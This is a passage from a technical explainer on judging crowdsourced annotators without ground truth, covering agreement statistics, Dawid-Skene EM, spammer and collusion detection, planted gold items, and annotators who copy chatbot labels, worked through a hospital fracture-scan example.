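Raw agreement works here because half the bones are broken and nobody favours one answer. Otherwise it can reward constant annotators, who always give the same answer. The remedy is to measure how often two annotators both say "fracture" and subtract how often they would both say it by chance, given how often each says it. The difference is π(1 − π)d₁d₂, where π is the share of broken bones and d is an annotator's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. At the original hospital, where 30% of scans show a fracture, the looker says "fracture" on 34% of scans and the guesser on 30%. Both say it on 10.2% of scans, which is the rate expected by chance, so the difference is zero, as it is for any pair that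 includes a constant annotator. Two lookers both say it on 25% of scans, compared with the 11.6% expected by chance.

For more than two categories, *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) expresses the rate at which two annotators agree as a sum over the possible true answers. Each term is the frequency of one possible answer times the probability that the two annotators give the same label when that answer is true.

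### Why it takes three

The rate at which A and B agree gives the hospital only one equation for two unknowns, A's accuracy and B's. A rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 100% and 74%, or about 85% each. A third annotator adds one unknown and two equations, one for agreement with A and one for agreement with B, so the hospital then has three equations for three unknowns.

The third annotator has to be informative, though. With D in place of C, the calculation for A becomes 0.48 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. The hospital would learn that D is guessing, because A and B agree with each other more often than they would by chance and neither does so with D. It would not learn which of A and B is better.

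Three annotators also give as many independent frequencies as unknowns when sensitivity and specificity differ and the share of fractures is unknown. The seven unknowns are that share and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity. The annotators' labels can form eight combinations, whose frequencies add up to 1, so seven of the frequencies are independent. Two annotators leave five unknowns and give only three independent frequencies.

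Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, proved the matching result for noisy labels in general. If an item's labels are independent given the true answer and share one transition matrix, three informative labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify that matrix, up to a renaming of the answers. "Informative" means that no row of the matrix is a weighted sum of the others, which for yes-or-no labels excludes only spammers.

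Their proof of sufficiency uses a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. The theorem assigns each annotator's matrix a rank, the largest number r for which every set of r rows is linearly independent. For the theorem to apply to three annotators and K possible answers, the ranks must add up to at least 2K + 2. On a yes-or-no question, three informative annotators have rank 2 each, which adds up to the required 6. If one of them is guessing, that annotator's two rows are identical, so the rank is 1 and the total falls to 5.

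A third label per scan is needed because two labels cannot distinguish some situations. In one, 70% of the bones are broken, and annotators mislabel 20% of broken bones and 20% of intact ones. In another, 80% are broken, and annotators miss 24.2% of fractures but wrongly report one on 7% of intact bones. In both situations, two annotators would both say "fracture" on about 46% of scans and both say "no fracture" on about 22%. A third label separates them, because exactly two of the three annotators would say "fracture" on 29.8% of scans in the first situation and 33.6% in the second.

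The theorem applies to each item separately, so errors can depend on the item. But it requires knowing the exact probability of every combination of labels for that item, and three labels on one scan are only a single draw from those probabilities. To estimate these probabilities, a learner has to pool scans that it believes are alike.

Pooling labels from similar items can substitute for having extra annotators. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) takes datasets with one label per item and borrows the labels of each item's two nearest neighbours. This requires all three items to have the same true answer. Liu and colleagues report that more than 99% of items met this requirement when the program that judged similarity had learned from clean labels, and roughly 80% when it had learned from noisy ones. Borrowing won't expose an annotator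 who misses every hairline fracture, because the nearest neighbours of a hairline fracture are probably hairline fractures too, with the same wrong label.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Agreement rates leave out part of the evidence, such as which scans the annotators disagreed on. The Dawid-Skene model uses every label. It assumes that each true answer occurs with a fixed frequency, and that each annotator then gives a label with the probabilities in the matching row of their own confusion matrix, regardless of what the others do. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of the labels L₁ to L_M on one scan is

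π · Pr(L₁ | broken) · … · Pr(L_M | broken) + (1 − π) · Pr(L₁ | intact) · … · Pr(L_M | intact)

Suppose A and B say "fracture" while C and D say "no fracture". The first half of the formula is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.054, and the second is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0035. The vote is tied, but the probability that the bone is broken is 0.054 / 0.0575, or 94%.

The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these sums, one for each scan. Fitting the model means finding the confusion matrices and the value of π that maximize this likelihood. The hospital could get each confusion matrix by counting if it had the true answers, and it could work out the probable answers if it had the confusion matrices, but it has neither.

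### One round of expectation-maximisation

The expectation-maximisation algorithm, or EM, starts from a rough guess at the answers and alternates between the two calculations:

1. **Start.** Give each scan a provisional probability of being broken, usually the share of annotators who said "fracture".
2. **M-step (maximisation).** Estimate π and each annotator's confusion matrix, using the probabilities as fractional counts. A scan at 0.75 counts as three-quarters of a broken bone and one-quarter of an intact one.
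3. **E-step (expectation).** Use these estimates to recalculate the probability for each scan.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Here is one round on six scans, with F for "fracture" and a dash for "no fracture":

| Scan | A | B | C | D | Starting probability | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | F | F | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 2 | F | F | F | – | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 3 | F | F | – | – | 0.50 | 0.68 |
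| 4 | – | – | – | – | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 5 | – | – | – | F | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 6 | – | – | F | F | 0.50 | 0.32 |

In the M-step, the starting probabilities add up to 3 broken bones across the 6 scans, so π is 0.5. A said "fracture" on scans 1, 2 and 3, which count as 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.25 broken bones, so A's estimated sensitivity is 2.25 / 3 = 75%. The same calculation gives 75% for B and C. D said "fracture" on scans 1, 5 and 6, which count as 1.75 broken bones, so D's estimated sensitivity is 58%. The table is symmetrical, so each annotator's specificity equals their sensitivity.

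Scan 3, where the vote is tied, illustrates the E-step. An annotator who is right 75% of the time is three times as likely to say "fracture" about a broken bone as about an intact one, so the "fracture" labels from A and B each multiply the odds of a fracture by 3. C's "no fracture" divides the odds by 3, and D's divides them by only 0.583 / 0.417 = 1.4. The resulting odds are 9 / 4.2, or about 2.1 to 1, which is a probability of 0.68.

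EM has broken both ties in favor of the labels A and B gave. The next M-step moves the estimates further apart, to 87% for A and B, 75% for C and 45% for D. With more rounds, they end at 100% for A and B, 67% for C and 33% for D. Six scans are far too few to conclude that any annotator is perfect. A and B never disagreed, and the algorithm would produce the same estimates if they had copied from each other.

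No round can lower the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". But it can stop at a local maximum instead of the best solution overall. If every scan started at 0.5, all the annotators would look like guessers and the E-step would return 0.5 for every scan, so the estimates would never change.

Liu and Wang (2019) point out in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* that EM's final answers amount to a weighted vote. If an annotator is as accurate on broken bones as on intact ones, the weight of their vote is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is their accuracy. With their true accuracies, A's weight is 2.20, B's is 1.39, C's is 0.85 and D's is 0. An annotator who is right 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so each of their labels counts as a vote for the opposite label.

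The "true answer" here is whichever hidden yes or no best explains the pattern of agreement. Suppose A, B and C report a fracture for every patient over 70, apart from occasional slips, and only D examines the scans. The patient's age best explains their agreement, so EM would estimate that A, B and C are accurate and that D is not.

### Finding the spammers

Because the rows of a spammer's confusion matrix are identical, the spammer's label multiplies both halves of the formula by the same number in the E-step and cancels out. To measure how close an annotator comes to this, Raykar and Yu extended their spammer score to any number of categories C. Write α_ck for the probability that the annotator gives label k when the truth is c:

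S = [1 / (C(C − 1))] · Σ over pairs of rows c < c′ · Σₖ (α_ck − α_c′k)²

If every row is 50%, 25%, 25%, the score is 0. A perfect annotator scores 1. An annotator who always recognises displaced fractures but tosses a coin to choose between hairline fractures and intact bones scores 0.5.

The simplest way to use the score is to run EM, calculate S for every annotator and drop those near zero. Raykar and Yu saw two problems with this. Nobody knows where to set the cutoff, and the spammers have already distorted the estimates for everyone else. Their algorithm, SpEM, starts with a mild presumption that each annotator is a spammer. The presumption weakens for annotators whose labels fit the estimated answers and strengthens for the rest. When the presumption for an annotator passes a cutoff, SpEM removes that annotator and estimates everything again.

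They tested SpEM on simulated labels from 5 good annotators, with sensitivities and specificities between 65% and 85%, and up to 100 spammers, all labelling the same 100 items. SpEM identified almost 90% of the spammers and plain EM about 40%. This comparison overstates SpEM's advantage because, for plain EM, an annotator counted as a spammer only if estimated sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 fell within 0.05 of zero. Someone who labels 50 broken and 50 intact bones by tossing a fair coin will fall within that band only about 38% of the time, even when the right answers are known. A wider band would have caught more spammers, but with more false positives.

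SpEM's answers were only slightly more accurate than EM's, mainly when spammers made up more than 70% of the annotators, and with enough items the difference vanished. The results on real labels from online workers were similar:

| Task | Annotators SpEM removed | Accuracy with SpEM | With EM | With majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell two species of blue bird apart | 11 of 39 | 91% | 90% | 76% |
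| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 12 of 164 | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| Decide which of two events came first | 3 of 76 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Decide whether a headline is positive or negative | 1 of 38 | 86% | 86% | 80% |

Removing more than a quarter of the bird annotators gained only one point over plain EM, presumably because EM had already given those annotators little weight. The score is more useful for deciding whom to pay or hire again.

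The score needs a fair number of labels per person. In the event-ordering task, half of the workers labelled 16 items or fewer. An annotator who is right 80% of the time has a score of 0.36. If that annotator labels 16 items and 8 are positive, the estimate of sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 has a standard error of 0.2 around its true value of 0.6. Raykar and Yu therefore ranked annotators by the bottom of a 95% confidence interval, which ranks people with few labels low even if they did good work.

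One of their datasets came from 33 volunteers who classified Irish news articles as positive, negative or irrelevant to the economy. One low-ranked volunteer had evidently read the articles, since the researchers who ran that project remembered this person as a "quirky annotator" who argued at length about what the question meant and changed strategy at least once.

### Spectral methods

EM's result depends on where it starts, and a good starting point comes from spectral methods, which are named after a matrix's spectrum, or set of eigenvalues. In a square table of the products b₁b₂ for A, B, C and D, every row is a multiple of the same list, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Standard matrix routines can extract that list from the whole table, although the diagonal needs separate treatment because annotators always agree with themselves. With 100 annotators, there are 4,950 pairs and only 100 unknowns,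 so errors in individual agreement rates largely average out.

That version assumes one accuracy per annotator. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016) handle full confusion matrices in *Spectral Methods Meet EM*. They divide the annotators into three groups and average the labels within each group. They recover each group's average confusion matrix from how these averaged labels vary together, two groups at a time and all three at once. They then estimate each annotator's matrix by comparing that person's labels with those of a group the person doesn't belong to, and use these estimates as the starting point for EM.

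Zhang and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, even a single round of EM starting from the spectral estimates comes within a logarithmic factor of the best accuracy any method could guarantee. Within each group of annotators, the average probability of the right label must exceed that of any particular wrong one, so some members can be spammers or worse. In experiments the method was about as accurate as the best existing approach and better than several others. They note that spectral estimates without the EM stage sometimes do worse than EM run from several random starting points, because the spectral error can grow sharply when the matrices are close to uninformative.

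### Hard items

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that an annotator has the same chance of error on every broken bone. In practice, some fractures are harder than others, and several annotators tend to get the same hard ones wrong. Suppose that every annotator is right on the easy half of the scans and right 60% of the time on the hard half. Each annotator's accuracy is then 80%. Two of them agree on all the easy scans and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall, from which the agreement formula estimates an accuracy of 86%. Shared difficulty therefore makes honest annotators look more accurate than they are. AI judges that share weaknesses cause the same problem.

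Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty to the model. In their system, known as GLAD, the probability that an annotator labels an item correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and β, always positive, is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 55% of the time when β is 0.1. A guesser has an ability of zero and is right half the time on everything, and an adversarial annotator has a negative ability. EM estimates the abilities, the difficulties and the answers together. An annotator who happened to receive the hard scans no longer looks worse than a colleague who received the easy ones.

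GLAD gives each annotator only one number, so it cannot describe someone who is good at spotting fractures but often sees them in intact bones. It also needs a number β for every item, which is hard to estimate from two or three labels. Because β is always positive, GLAD gives a capable annotator at least an even chance of being right on any item, however hard. If three capable annotators all miss the same hairline fracture, GLAD will label the bone intact and the scan easy.

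### When a majority vote is enough

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that majority voting treats all annotators as equally reliable. If they are, weighting their votes by accuracy changes nothing, and it may change nothing even if their accuracies differ. When A disagrees with B and C, for example, A's vote has a weight of 2.20 and theirs total 2.23, so B and C still win. For these three annotators, the majority vote and the ideal weighted vote always give the same answer, and both are right 90.2% of the time, barely better than A alone.

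With D added, the weighted vote gives D no weight and stays at 90.2%, but a majority vote of all four, with ties broken by a coin toss, drops to about 83%.

The weights also have to be estimated from the labels. For 100 annotators and ten categories, the confusion matrices contain 9,000 free parameters, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that the number of labels must grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters. In Raykar and Yu's simulations, majority voting did about as well as EM and SpEM when each annotator labelled only a few items, and it seemed to do better than both when positive cases were rare. If only 5 of 100 bones are broken, each annotator's sensitivity is estimated from five scans, and using such an estimate to weight annotators can be worse than weighting them all equally.

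Their results on real data were similarly mixed. On the headlines, EM and SpEM beat the majority vote by six points of accuracy, but the majority vote was better at ranking positive headlines above negative ones, with an AUC of 0.94 against 0.91 and 0.90. A hospital deciding which scans to recheck first needs a good ranking, so it might do best to count votes for that and still use the confusion matrices to decide which annotators to keep.

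## Coordinated false labels and the need for trusted answers

The agreement rates among A, B and C fit accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, but they fit 10%, 20% and 30% equally well. Collecting more scans won't show which set is correct, because a group of honest annotators and a group of consistent liars can produce exactly the same labels.

### Why the labels cannot rule out a crowd of liars

Two annotators agree with probability (1 + b₁b₂) / 2. If every b changes sign, every agreement rate stays the same, because (−b₁)(−b₂) = b₁b₂.

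The full pattern of labels gives no more help. If we swap "broken" and "intact" throughout the Dawid-Skene formula, π becomes 1 − π and each annotator's two rows change places. The two halves of the formula also change places, so their sum stays the same. With K possible answers, there are K! ways to match the model's hidden answers to the real ones, or 24 for the anaesthetists' four-point scale, and the labels fit all of them equally well.

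Knowing the usual share of fractures can show which of the two solutions is right. At the original hospital, 30% of scans show a fracture, so the reversed solution would put the share at 70%, which the hospital would notice. In the new batch, half of the bones are broken, so both solutions give a share of 50%.

Most methods assume that the majority of annotators beat chance. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) instead assumes that the annotators' average accuracy is above chance, and also requires at least three informative annotators. These assumptions can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Three annotators with accuracies of 60%, 60% and 5% produce the same agreement rates as three with 40%, 40% and 95%. A learner that assumes most annotators beat chance will choose the first set, while one that assumes only that their average accuracy does will choose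 the second.

### Two annotators, one coin

Suppose E and F label the same batch as A and B. E tosses a coin for each scan and F copies the result, so neither opens a file. A and B agree on 74% of the scans, E and F agree on 100%, and each of the four mixed pairs agrees on 50%.

The Dawid-Skene model allows only one hidden answer per scan, which could be either the state of the bone or the coin. If it is the state of the bone, then E and F are independent guessers who happened to agree 1,000 times in a row. If it is the coin, then E and F are always right, and A and B are independent guessers who happened to agree about 740 times out of 1,000. Both coincidences are very unlikely, but the labels are about 10²⁴⁹ times as probable if the hidden answer is the coin.

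EM also favors E and F. Starting from the share of votes for "fracture", it first estimates 68.5% accuracy for A and B and 75% for E and F. After the second round, the estimates are 62% and 84%. By the same comparison of probabilities, three honest annotators as accurate as A would still be too few to outweigh the coin, but four would be enough.

Copying honest labels does similar damage. If a newcomer copies all of C's labels, the model fits C's labels better than it fits the truth. It then rates C and the copier as perfect, A as 66% accurate and B as 62%, which is how often A and B each agree with C.

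The hospital can at least discover that something is wrong. With a single truth, b_A b_E × b_B b_F must equal b_A b_B × b_E b_F, because both are products of the same four numbers. Here the first product is 0 and the second is 0.48. So there must be two groups, each agreeing about something different, but the labels don't show which group is agreeing about bones.

### Separating the groups

Traganitis and Giannakis turned this kind of inconsistency into a detector for colluding annotators. It starts from a table of how often each pair agrees. For honest annotators choosing among K answers, each column of the table is a weighted sum of at most K² basic columns, because an honest annotator's confusion matrix has only K² entries. Colluders agree with one another in ways that need not fit this pattern. The detector works in three steps:

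1. It splits the table into a part with this simple structure and a part containing isolated oddities.
2. It tries to write each annotator's column as a combination of other annotators' columns, then divides the annotators into two groups according to whose columns help to reproduce whose.
3. It declares one group honest. This takes outside information, either that most annotators are honest or that one particular annotator is.

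The method needs more than K² honest annotators, so at least five for a yes-or-no question. It also assumes that the colluders have not seen the honest annotators' labels.

The researchers tested the detector on simulated labels from 60 annotators, who each labelled about a fifth of 5,000 items with three possible answers. The attackers all gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the right answer on the rest. As the share of attackers grew, EM's accuracy quickly dropped to about 50%, while the detector identified the attackers almost perfectly. The researchers also put simulated attackers among the annotators in six real datasets, where the version with one trusted annotator beat every rival method when the attackers agreed on wrong answers for 90% of the items. On some datasets, accuracy dipped when only 10% of annotators were attackers.

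Attackers who colluded on only some items were harder to detect. In one simulation, 30% of the annotators colluded on a chosen subset of items and made ordinary, independent errors on the rest. When that subset was small, the detector put all the annotators in one group and found no attackers.

### What a few trusted answers restore

Choosing between the two solutions takes little outside information. The weighted vote of A, B and C is right on 90.2% of scans if they are honest and wrong on 90.2% if they are reversing their answers. If the hospital confirms the correct answers for five scans and picks the solution that matches more of them, it will choose correctly more than 99% of the time.

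The trusted scans also make the untrusted ones useful. With a thousand scans labelled by all three annotators, the standard error of A's estimated accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points, once the hospital knows the sign. The hospital would need about 144 trusted scans, instead of five, to reach that precision from trusted scans alone.

### When most of the crowd is unreliable

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies the case where reliable raters are a minority. A manager wants to find the best fraction β of a large set of items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning that their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The others can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. Each rater rates k randomly chosen items, and the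 manager rates k₀.

With 99% probability, the manager can pick a set whose average quality is within ε of the best possible if k is at least of order 1/(βα³ε⁴) and k₀ is at least of order log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²). Neither bound depends on the number of raters or items when the two numbers are equal.

The algorithm first estimates which items each rater would put in the top group. Two raters will rarely have rated the same item, so the algorithm fills in the missing ratings by looking for a small number of shared opinions that explain most of the data. The reliable raters agree with one another, so they form one large group. If they make up a fraction α of all raters, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, which means at most two when 40% of the raters are reliable. The algorithm then uses the manager's own ratings to choose which opinions to keep.

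Without those ratings, the task is impossible once reliable raters are a minority. The adversaries could pick a random set of items and praise them just as consistently as the reliable raters praise the good ones.

The guarantee describes how the work grows, and following it literally would be impractical. With α = 0.4, β = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the manager would rate about 1,500 items and each rater about 520,000. Steinhardt and colleagues doubt that their bound for raters is the best possible, and the one they hope for would reduce the 520,000 to about 300.

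*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extended the idea from ratings to data in general. A fraction α of the data is genuine, and an adversary may choose the rest. If α is one half, the false data can be a shifted copy of the genuine data, so no algorithm can always return the right answer. But an algorithm may be able to return a short list that contains the right answer, which is called list-decodable learning.

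The clearest result is about estimating an average. Suppose each data point is a list of d measurements, and the genuine points have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. Given at least d/α points, the algorithm produces a list of order 1/α candidate averages. With high probability, at least one of them is within a distance of order σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true average. If at least 51% of the data is genuine, one candidate is enough. This works because false points close to the genuine ones can't move the average far, while those far away form their own clusters, and each large cluster adds one candidate to the list.

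Choosing from a list of m candidates takes only about log(m) trusted points. But the list's error bound doesn't shrink with more untrusted data, and the chosen candidate inherits that error. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) attributes the large errors of learners that combine earlier lists with trusted data to the lists' poor accuracy, and studies how accurate a list can be.

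The general theory is weaker for labels. Charikar and colleagues note that their bound is essentially uninformative for a standard linear classifier, because a classifier that ignores its input would also satisfy the bound. Guarantees are still possible for particular rules, such as threshold rules, which answer yes when a score passes a cutoff. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that a learner with some trusted data can find such a rule even if most of the crowd is adversarial, provided the remaining annotators are right more often than not on every item.

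### One check between two rivals

A learner can get by with a single trusted answer if it has two advisers and knows that one of them is honest. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, applied this to choosing the more accurate of two models. The advisers, whom they call provers, know the right answers or can obtain them, while the learner finds each right answer expensive. In simplified form, the procedure is:

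1. Draw random items on which the two models disagree. Items on which they agree can't affect which is better when every error counts the same.
2. Ask both provers for the right answers to these items.
3. If the provers contradict each other on an item, find out the right answer to that one item. This exposes the dishonest prover.
4. Use the other prover's answers to count which model was right more often.

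The learner then picks, with high probability, a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. It needs on the order of 1 + 1/ε² items, or about 100 when ε is 0.1. For other error measures, the factor is 3 + ε. With one prover instead of two, a comparable guarantee would require the right answers to almost all possible items.

Step 1 is the difficult part when the models rarely disagree, because random sampling might never find an item they disagree on. The provers therefore help find these items, under a protocol that stops a dishonest prover from choosing favourable ones. In the worst case, the honest prover's work grows exponentially with the size of the items, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this.

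The hospital could not rely on the single check, because its honest annotators make mistakes. When A disagrees with a coin-tosser about a scan, A is right 90% of the time. A hospital that confirmed one of these scans and dismissed whoever got it wrong would dismiss A one time in ten. And if both advisers collude, they never contradict each other, so the check never happens.

### Errors that every supervisor shares

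A learner also can't always tell from unlabelled data whether training on a supervisor's labels will help. This matters most when the supervisor is weak, meaning less capable than the model it trains. A student model can become more accurate than its weak supervisor if it doesn't learn some of the supervisor's errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which the student can't tell from anything it observes whether this will happen.

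Three coin flips describe each item: u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. Supervisor 1 labels the item 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 labels it −2u + z − v. The student can detect u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2. The right answer is either ½u + v for every item or the exact opposite for every item. The mean squared errors are:

| | Right answer is ½u + v | Right answer is −½u − v |
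|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained by supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained by supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The items, the labels and the trained students are the same in both columns, but training on supervisor 1's labels increases the error in one and reduces it in the other. The best share of supervisor 1's labels in the training mixture also changes, from five-eighths to three-eighths. Without trusted labels, any method of predicting whether training will help must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

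More generally, if the right answers all shifted by some amount and each supervisor's errors shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction, every label would stay the same. Comparing supervisors therefore shows how their errors differ but not the error they share.

Trusted labels can supply the missing information, and the number required depends more on the number of supervisors than on the size of the student. With m supervisors, choosing the best mixture requires estimating at most m − 1 missing quantities. Estimating them from n trusted labels adds an expected loss of order (m − 1)/n times the noise variance. Li and Cai proved these results for squared error and for students that respond linearly to their labels, and their experiments are all synthetic. The theory covers ordinary fine-tuning of a language model only where a linear approximation describes it well.

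### How much planted items can detect

In practice, the usual way to use trusted answers is to plant them. The hospital mixes scans with confirmed diagnoses into an annotator's work and counts how many the annotator gets right. It should plant equal numbers of broken and intact bones, so that a constant annotator scores only 50%. With 20 planted scans, the results for three possible pass marks are:

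| Pass mark | Coin-tosser passes | 90%-accurate annotator fails | 80%-accurate annotator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13% | 0.04% | 3% |
| 15 | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| 17 | 0.1% | 13% | 59% |

A pass mark of 15 separates A from a coin-tosser very well, but it rejects one in five annotators who are as good as B. It is also too lenient on partial effort, since someone with A's skill who examines half the scans and guesses the rest will pass 42% of the time.

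A 1% false-positive rate can still produce many false accusations. If 50 of 1,000 annotators label by coin toss and the rest are as good as A, the test flags about 49 coin-tossers and 11 honest annotators.

More planted scans reduce both kinds of error. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of planted items should be the square root of the number of labels an annotator provides. For 1,000 scans, that is about 32. With a pass mark of 24, a coin-tosser would pass about 0.4% of the time and A would fail about 0.3%.

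The planted answers have to be right. If one of the 20 is wrong, A's chance of failing rises from 1.1% to 3.3%. Right answers are especially hard to establish for judgements about which of two chatbot replies is better, since honest people often disagree. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, suggest planting the pairs on which a model trained to predict human preferences is most confident. In most of the six datasets they examined, when they took the tenth of pairs on which the model was most confident, people's choices matched the model's on more than 90% of them.

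Planted items should also look like the rest of the work. Liu and colleagues compared realistic planted pairs with explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option", an attention check also common in surveys. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they measured accuracy on the ordinary questions. The gap between annotators who passed every check and those who failed at least one was larger when the checks were realistic pairs than when they were instructions.

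Planting more items has less effect on annotators who adjust their effort to the test. With 2,000 planted scans and a pass mark of 75%, someone with A's skill could toss a coin on 30% of the scans and still pass more than 99.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues proved a general version of this. The uncertainty about who earns a bonus falls exponentially with the number of planted items, n, if effort is fixed, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) if annotators choose their effort with the test in mind.

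### Recognised items and selective lies

The calculations above assume that annotators treat planted scans like any others. An annotator with A's skill who can recognise all 20 planted scans could examine only those, guess the other 980 and pass 99% of the time. Recognising just ten would give an annotator who otherwise labels by coin toss a 40% chance of passing, up from 2%.

Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can exploit the small size of the planted set. Suppose each annotator gets the same 20 planted scans and 980 others drawn at random from a pool of 100,000. Two annotators who compare their work will find that they share the planted scans and about ten others. If a third joins them, all three will share the 20 planted scans and, about one time in eleven, an ordinary scan.

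The hospital can avoid this by choosing which scans to confirm after the labels come in. Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm also collects the manager's own ratings last, so the adversaries cannot adapt to them.

Late checks don't stop an annotator who lies rarely. Someone with A's skill who reverses the answers for ten particular patients out of 1,000 is still about 89% accurate overall, and fails the 20-scan test 1.6% of the time instead of 1.1%. A random check of 20 scans has an 82% chance of including none of the ten. The hospital would have to confirm about 260 scans to have a 95% chance of including even one, and a single wrong answer would look like an honest mistake. If the hospital knows which patients someone might have a reason to lie about, it would do better to concentrate its checks on them.

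## Annotators who copy their labels from a language model

Two annotators who have never met will hand in nearly the same labels if they paste the same scans into the same chatbot. This is much as E and F did with their shared coin, except that most of the chatbot's answers are right.

### How common copying is

Most measurements come from written answers, where copying leaves traces. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell older human summaries from ChatGPT's, then ran it on 46 new ones. It marked 15 as machine-written with a probability cutoff of 98% and 21 with a cutoff of 50%, so the researchers estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries were machine-written. They also recorded keystrokes,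 which showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything. The classifier marked all five as human.

A month later the rate was about 30% on Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers, according to Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. Telling workers not to use a model and showing them the text as an image reduced the rate from 28% to 16%. Asking workers afterwards was less useful, since only 11 of the 31 with the plainest signs of copying, such as text from ChatGPT's interface, admitted it.

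In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each platform. They flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of those on Mechanical Turk, mostly for copying questions out of the survey and pasting long answers in.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed language-model use in their data. Worried researchers were probably more likely to respond, while some of the other 56 may never have checked. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

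Companies that sell labels face the same problem. *Inc.* magazine obtained internal documents from Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, about a program called "Bulba Experts" that served Google's AI systems. Landymore reports in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that the documents describe contributors flooding the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers still got paid. Supervisors were advised to screen entries with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect ChatGPT's writing. A Scale AI spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company's safeguards removed spam before customers received anything. The documents, as reported, don't show how much of the spam reached Google.

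None of these figures measures how often annotators copy labels. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that three current chatbots answered correctly. The flagged participants got it right 67% of the time, compared with 91% for everyone else. Xu and Malkin suspect that some flagged participants used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly, which would mean they guessed the labels rather than copying them. But people do copy short answers when it benefits them. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), some participants earned a bonus for solving tasks themselves and then submitted the AI's recommendation anyway.

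### Why agreement favours copiers

A one-word label has no writing style, so detectors of machine-written text can't tell whether a model produced it. Comparing annotators' labels doesn't help much either. At the original hospital, two lookers agree on 82% of the scans, a looker and a copier on 80.6%, and two copiers on all of them. In a group of eight lookers and two copiers, each copier agrees with the other nine annotators 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 81.7% for each looker, so ranking annotators by agreement would put the copiers at the top.

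The Prolific summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues classified as machine-written were also more alike than the human ones, and they kept more of the abstracts' essential terms (40% against 31%).

Paying for accuracy gives annotators little reason to look. The annotator who looks is right on 90% of scans and the one who copies is right on 88.2%, so to make looking worthwhile, the bonus for each right label would have to be about 56 times what examining a scan costs the annotator. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes the general problem, in which the payment needed to sustain effort grows in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. It proposes planting "sentinel" tasks so that the reward for effort no longer depends on that error rate.

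The hospital could plant scans that the chatbot mislabels and whose correct labels have been confirmed. An annotator who copies the chatbot would get all of them wrong, while one who examines the scans and makes errors independently of the chatbot would get nine in ten right. An annotator who reverses the chatbot's answers would also get them right, so the hospital should mix in scans that the chatbot labels correctly. This test requires trusted answers, which may not exist for matters of taste or offence.

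### Paying for predictions about peers

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, scores annotators without using trusted answers. Their method rewards a report for how well it predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer (*Theorist Toolbox*, 2026).

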